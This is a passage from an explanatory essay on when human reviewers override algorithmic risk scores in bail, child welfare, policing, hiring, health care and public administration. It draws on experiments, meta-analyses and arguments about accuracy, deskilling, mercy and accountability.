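| Eva | Infection rate among similar travellers | Border agents, who could add travellers | They chose 0.6% of arrivals | Almost nothing | A needless test and a day or two of isolation |
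| nH Predict | Days in a nursing facility | Coordinators, who may approve more days, and physicians | Not public | Missed targets and discipline, the families allege | Care that ends too soon |
| VioGén | Another attack | Police officers, upwards only | About 5% of ratings | More work for busy colleagues | Too little protection, at worst their life |
| Bail scores | A missed court date or new arrest | Judges, in either direction | 18% in one city, about 24% in a Wisconsin county | Blame if someone they release commits a crime | Jail without a conviction |
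| AMAS | Chance of finding work | Advisers, in either direction | Unknown, as Austria never introduced it nationally | Time in a short consultation | A course or wage subsidy |
| Job test at 15 firms | How long a recruit will stay | Hiring managers | 22% of the exceptions they could have made | Little | A job |

The percentages can't be ranked because each measures something different. The consequences of a mistake are easier to compare. An unnecessary test at the Greek border delayed a traveller by a day or two. In the other systems, someone can lose their health, liberty or income, and the person who might correct the mistake often has a reason not to. With nH Predict and VioGén, employees make trouble for themselves if they depart from the algorithm's answer to help the patient or the woman.

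The risk of blame does not always determine whether people override an algorithm. Judges mostly face blame for releasing people, yet in the large mid-Atlantic city they overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release.

Bail and hiring are the only areas where researchers have measured whether departing from the algorithm's answer helped, so the table has no column for it. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, and managers who often overruled the job test hired people who left sooner. Experiments in other settings help explain when people do better.

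### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To combine different kinds of results, they used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average performances by the usual spread in performance. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

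In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, as bail judges and Spanish police officers do. One of the studies used the same set-up for several tasks, and the table shows the share of correct answers in two of those tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

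If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and someone who always knew which answer to trust would have matched those figures. People came fairly close with the birds, but on the reviews they rejected more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The pooled results fit that idea. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Agencies usually buy a score because they expect it to predict better than their staff. When it does, giving staff the last word tends to reduce accuracy.

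Generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, and by late October 2026 had results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second result is based on less data. It also slightly understates how well the combinations did, because whichever side did better alone in an experiment may have been partly lucky.

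The two reviews differ on whether explanations help. The earlier one found that showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, while the later one linked explanations to a larger improvement over people working alone. The later review also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Other features of those experiments may account for this, but the result suggests that asking people to check a finished answer is a poor way to use them.

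Where nobody is prepared to let a formula decide, a risk score is still useful if it helps people make better decisions than they would alone. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, United States. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had widened. Some of the fall may have come from moving children out of their homes, and the trial did not test decisions made by the score alone.

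Designers can also build advice around what people get wrong. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With its help, they did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. The most accurate algorithm is therefore not always the one that helps people most. To design advice this way, an organisation needs data on how staff decide without help, which it can no longer collect once everyone sees a score.

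### When the score on the screen was wrong

A reviewer's most useful work may be noticing that a particular algorithmic answer makes no sense, and averages across thousands of decisions can hide that work. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this outside the laboratory.

Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each case from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from home, and another estimates the risk of a further call about the child. Staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

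Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff had clearly changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it meant asking a supervisor.

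The workers had heard the call, and they could look at many of the county records that the tool drew on. If a query returned zero for a family with a long history, a worker could open the file and see the history. Unlike Meehl's broken leg, which was missing from the records, the relevant facts here were probably often in them, and a worker only had to look at them to see that the number did not fit.

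The evidence is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. And "wrong" here means different from what the model should have shown, so the comparison measures whether staff noticed a faulty tool, not whether they protected the right children.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies that point in different directions. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In another study of the Allegheny hotline, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the gap in investigation rates between calls about Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% after staff had used their judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. The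 last two results are compatible, since staff may have limited a disparity that the tool would otherwise have produced.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Even a tool without faults is arbitrary in one respect, because two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. A decision may therefore depend on which model an organisation happened to use. A human reviewer might correct for that difference or let it affect the decision.

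Lee and colleagues tested this at a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 round. They built two models to predict admission, one using one year of past applications and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate, but on a scale of 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with a typical gap of two points. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw. Because neither model was clearly better, this avoided deliberately giving anyone a worse score than they deserved.

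Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed between models, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. Chance could easily explain that gap, so the choice of model does not seem to have influenced the officers much.

The result is only partly reassuring, because the data can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point. Where only 4% get in, one point would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment also can't show why the officers were unmoved. They may have understood that a 7 and a 5 were not very different, or they may have paid the score little attention, in which case they would have ignored anything useful in it along with the arbitrary part.

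The university had also introduced the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off or recommendation. The officers had essays and reference letters to read, and the university expected them to use their own judgement. A naviHealth coordinator with a target may react quite differently to an algorithm's answer.

The experiment also did not measure whether two officers would have made the same decision about one applicant. The Texas magistrates often disagreed on similar cases, which is a reason to doubt that the officers would have agreed.

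### What managers knew in Peru

Managers may know things about their staff that an algorithm does not use. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested the value of that knowledge in 2023, when it had a backlog of cases against companies. Managers had always assigned cases to legal analysts, but the agency built an algorithm to do it, partly to spread the work more evenly and to reach urgent cases before they expired.

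In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report an experiment covering 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, whom they randomly divided into two groups. An algorithm first drew up a list of cases for each analyst. The agency gave 56 analysts their lists, then erased the lists for the other 39 and had managers divide those cases among them.

Analysts with lists from the algorithm were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year, compared with an average completion rate of about 40%. The researchers found no sign that the slower work was better, since fines and appeals were much the same. The evidence for the delay is moderate. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the estimate is too imprecise to be useful evidence without adjustment for differences between the analysts and cases.

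The likely reason is that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case when managers assigned the work, and 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. The delays were concentrated among complex cases.

The researchers treat this as a sign of managers' unwritten knowledge about who writes well or copes with pressure. That is plausible, but the analysis measures experience using the agency's own personnel records, so a better algorithm could also have matched complex cases to experienced analysts. This algorithm ran before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not take account of who they were. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that managers beat this algorithm than that they knew something no algorithm could. Managers also had fewer analysts to think about than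 usual, which may have improved their choices.

A more limited use of the software worked better. The agency showed suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, and those cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time. The benefit was clearest where managers had assigned the work.

### Saving exceptions for later

Overriding an algorithm can use up something scarce, such as a housing place or a supervisor's patience, so a worker who makes one exception may be unable to make another.

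In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out when someone with a limited number of exceptions should use them. In their model, a rule gives each housing place to the neediest household, but a caseworker can make an exception and give it to one that would benefit more. Suppose the caseworker has one exception left and two decisions to make. Half the time, the rule already picks the household that would benefit more and an exception gains nothing, while the rest of the time an exception gains 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the exception for the second decision is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first only if it would gain more than 5.

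The same reasoning applies over longer periods. If most exceptions bring similar gains, the caseworker gains little by waiting and should use them steadily, but if a few would prevent a disaster, it makes sense to hold some back. Only the pattern of gains matters, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting and leaves the caseworker's choices the same.

The researchers compared this model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a short decision tree and counted departures from it. When the usual practice was to offer longer-term transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send someone to an emergency shelter instead if more transitional places had recently come free. A typical rise in vacancies was associated with 19% lower odds of this departure.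 The odds of any departure were 24% higher on Mondays than later in the working week.

Differences between the cases may explain some of this, since people who waited through a weekend could have been in worse difficulty by Monday. The data also do not show which departures from the algorithm's answer helped. But the findings suggest that whether someone gets an exception depends partly on when they ask. That matters for the proposal to cap how often a hiring manager may overrule a test. A cap would discourage careless exceptions, but an applicant with an excellent case might arrive after the manager had reached it.

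### Losing practice

To catch an algorithm's mistake, a person usually needs to be able to find the right answer without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors lost this ability at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compares examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

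A fall of 6 points among experienced specialists is worrying, but critics have questioned whether lost skill caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those done with AI, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a lapse of attention that would be easier to correct than lost skill. Randomly assigning some doctors to keep working without AI, then testing everyone unaided, would give a clearer answer.

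None of the studies of the seven systems tested whether the people using them lost skill. The Allegheny staff who resisted wrong scores were in their first few years with the tool, and their successors may have less experience of judging cases without it. Spanish police officers who joined after 2007 may never have judged a domestic violence case without the form. Asking officers to record their own rating before they see the formula's, as Ujué Agudo suggests, would also keep them in practice.

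### What a correct answer can leave out

These studies assess people's decisions by recorded results. Solove and Matsumi think this overlooks much of what a decision about a person involves. They reject the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, and they doubt that combining the two will reliably help. In their view, human and machine decisions differ in kind. A formula can estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, but it can't determine how much that likelihood should affect the sentence. There is also no correct sentence length to check the decision against.

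They also fear that a score draws attention to the question it answers and away from other questions. Telling people about a tool's limits may not prevent this. In an experiment they cite, participants read the warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires about COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, and the warnings had no significant effect on their decisions.

People can lose several things here, some of which depend more than others on a human being. One is being heard. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that automated assessments demean job applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. The harm would exist even if the tool treated every race and sex alike, and it falls mostly on people applying for lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres. The applicants who dropped out when an employer asked them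 to record an interview may have felt something similar.

A person can also give a reason that addresses the individual case. A score supports a statement about a group, such as that 30% of people with a certain record miss court. A judge might say instead that this defendant missed two hearings because of night shifts and still works nights. The defendant can answer that, perhaps by showing that the shifts have changed. Narayanan thinks organisations resist offering explanations and appeals because these need staff, and they often bought the software to save on staff. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over a system used to accuse people of welfare fraud.

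Mercy is harder to supply without human judgement. Solove and Matsumi point to an ancient debate over whether to apply the law strictly or make exceptions out of compassion. Like the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, they treat emotion as a way of noticing what matters as well as a source of error. A legislature can write some leniency into a formula, for example by ignoring a defendant's youth, but only for reasons it has thought of in advance. People often show mercy for reasons nobody expected.

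Narayanan gives an example of what happens when staff are not allowed to respond to the unexpected. Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator, saw a picture of a white family with a Black child above a caption saying that a home is not a home without a pet. Facebook banned dehumanising speech, but its detailed rules did not cover an insult that depended on the picture and caption together, and Ferguson could not persuade a manager to remove the post. Humans were applying the rules, so the loss came from removing their discretion, which can happen without a machine.

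Finally, a person can answer for the decision. But Solove and Matsumi cite research suggesting that automation can make the people who work with it feel less responsible. A caseworker who feels that the computer made the decision may not ask whether it was right, even when the caseworker's name is on the file.

Software might provide part of this. Narayanan describes a possible "street-level algorithm" that would explain its decisions, correct mistaken records, handle simple appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In August 2025 Narayanan thought such systems were not close, partly because language models could sound as if they understood a policy when they did not. The models have improved a great deal since then, and they seem most likely to take over explanations and corrections. But making an organisation answerable requires somebody with the power to change the decision and something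 to lose by getting it wrong.

### Officials who gave no reasons either

Many people never received a proper hearing, an explanation or mercy from officials. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls unwanted variation in judgement "noise" and argues that algorithms can remove it. A defendant who gets five minutes on a video link has barely been heard. Hiring managers left no record of why they overruled the test, and before 2018 a British liver patient could not easily find out why a surgeon had chosen someone else. Virginia's judges showed more mercy to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. A fair comparison has to be between the algorithm and officials as they were, with their usual workload.

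Solove and Matsumi accept that people decide inconsistently but see some value in it. They argue that inconsistent bias does less harm than the same bias in every decision, as when employers share a hiring model, and that differences between officials can reflect real disagreement in society about what is fair. The argument is much weaker for bail, because someone who draws a harsh magistrate is in jail that night and gains nothing from the fact that another magistrate would have granted release.

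Officials can also be vague about their aims. Narayanan, drawing on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, notes that administrators often agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. With a formula, someone has to choose a target before it can run, which can bring a hidden choice into the open, though not always. Narayanan thinks that algorithms in organ allocation have put saving the most life ahead of other ideas of fairness with little public debate. But British patient groups could at least name the five-year limit and ask for it to change.
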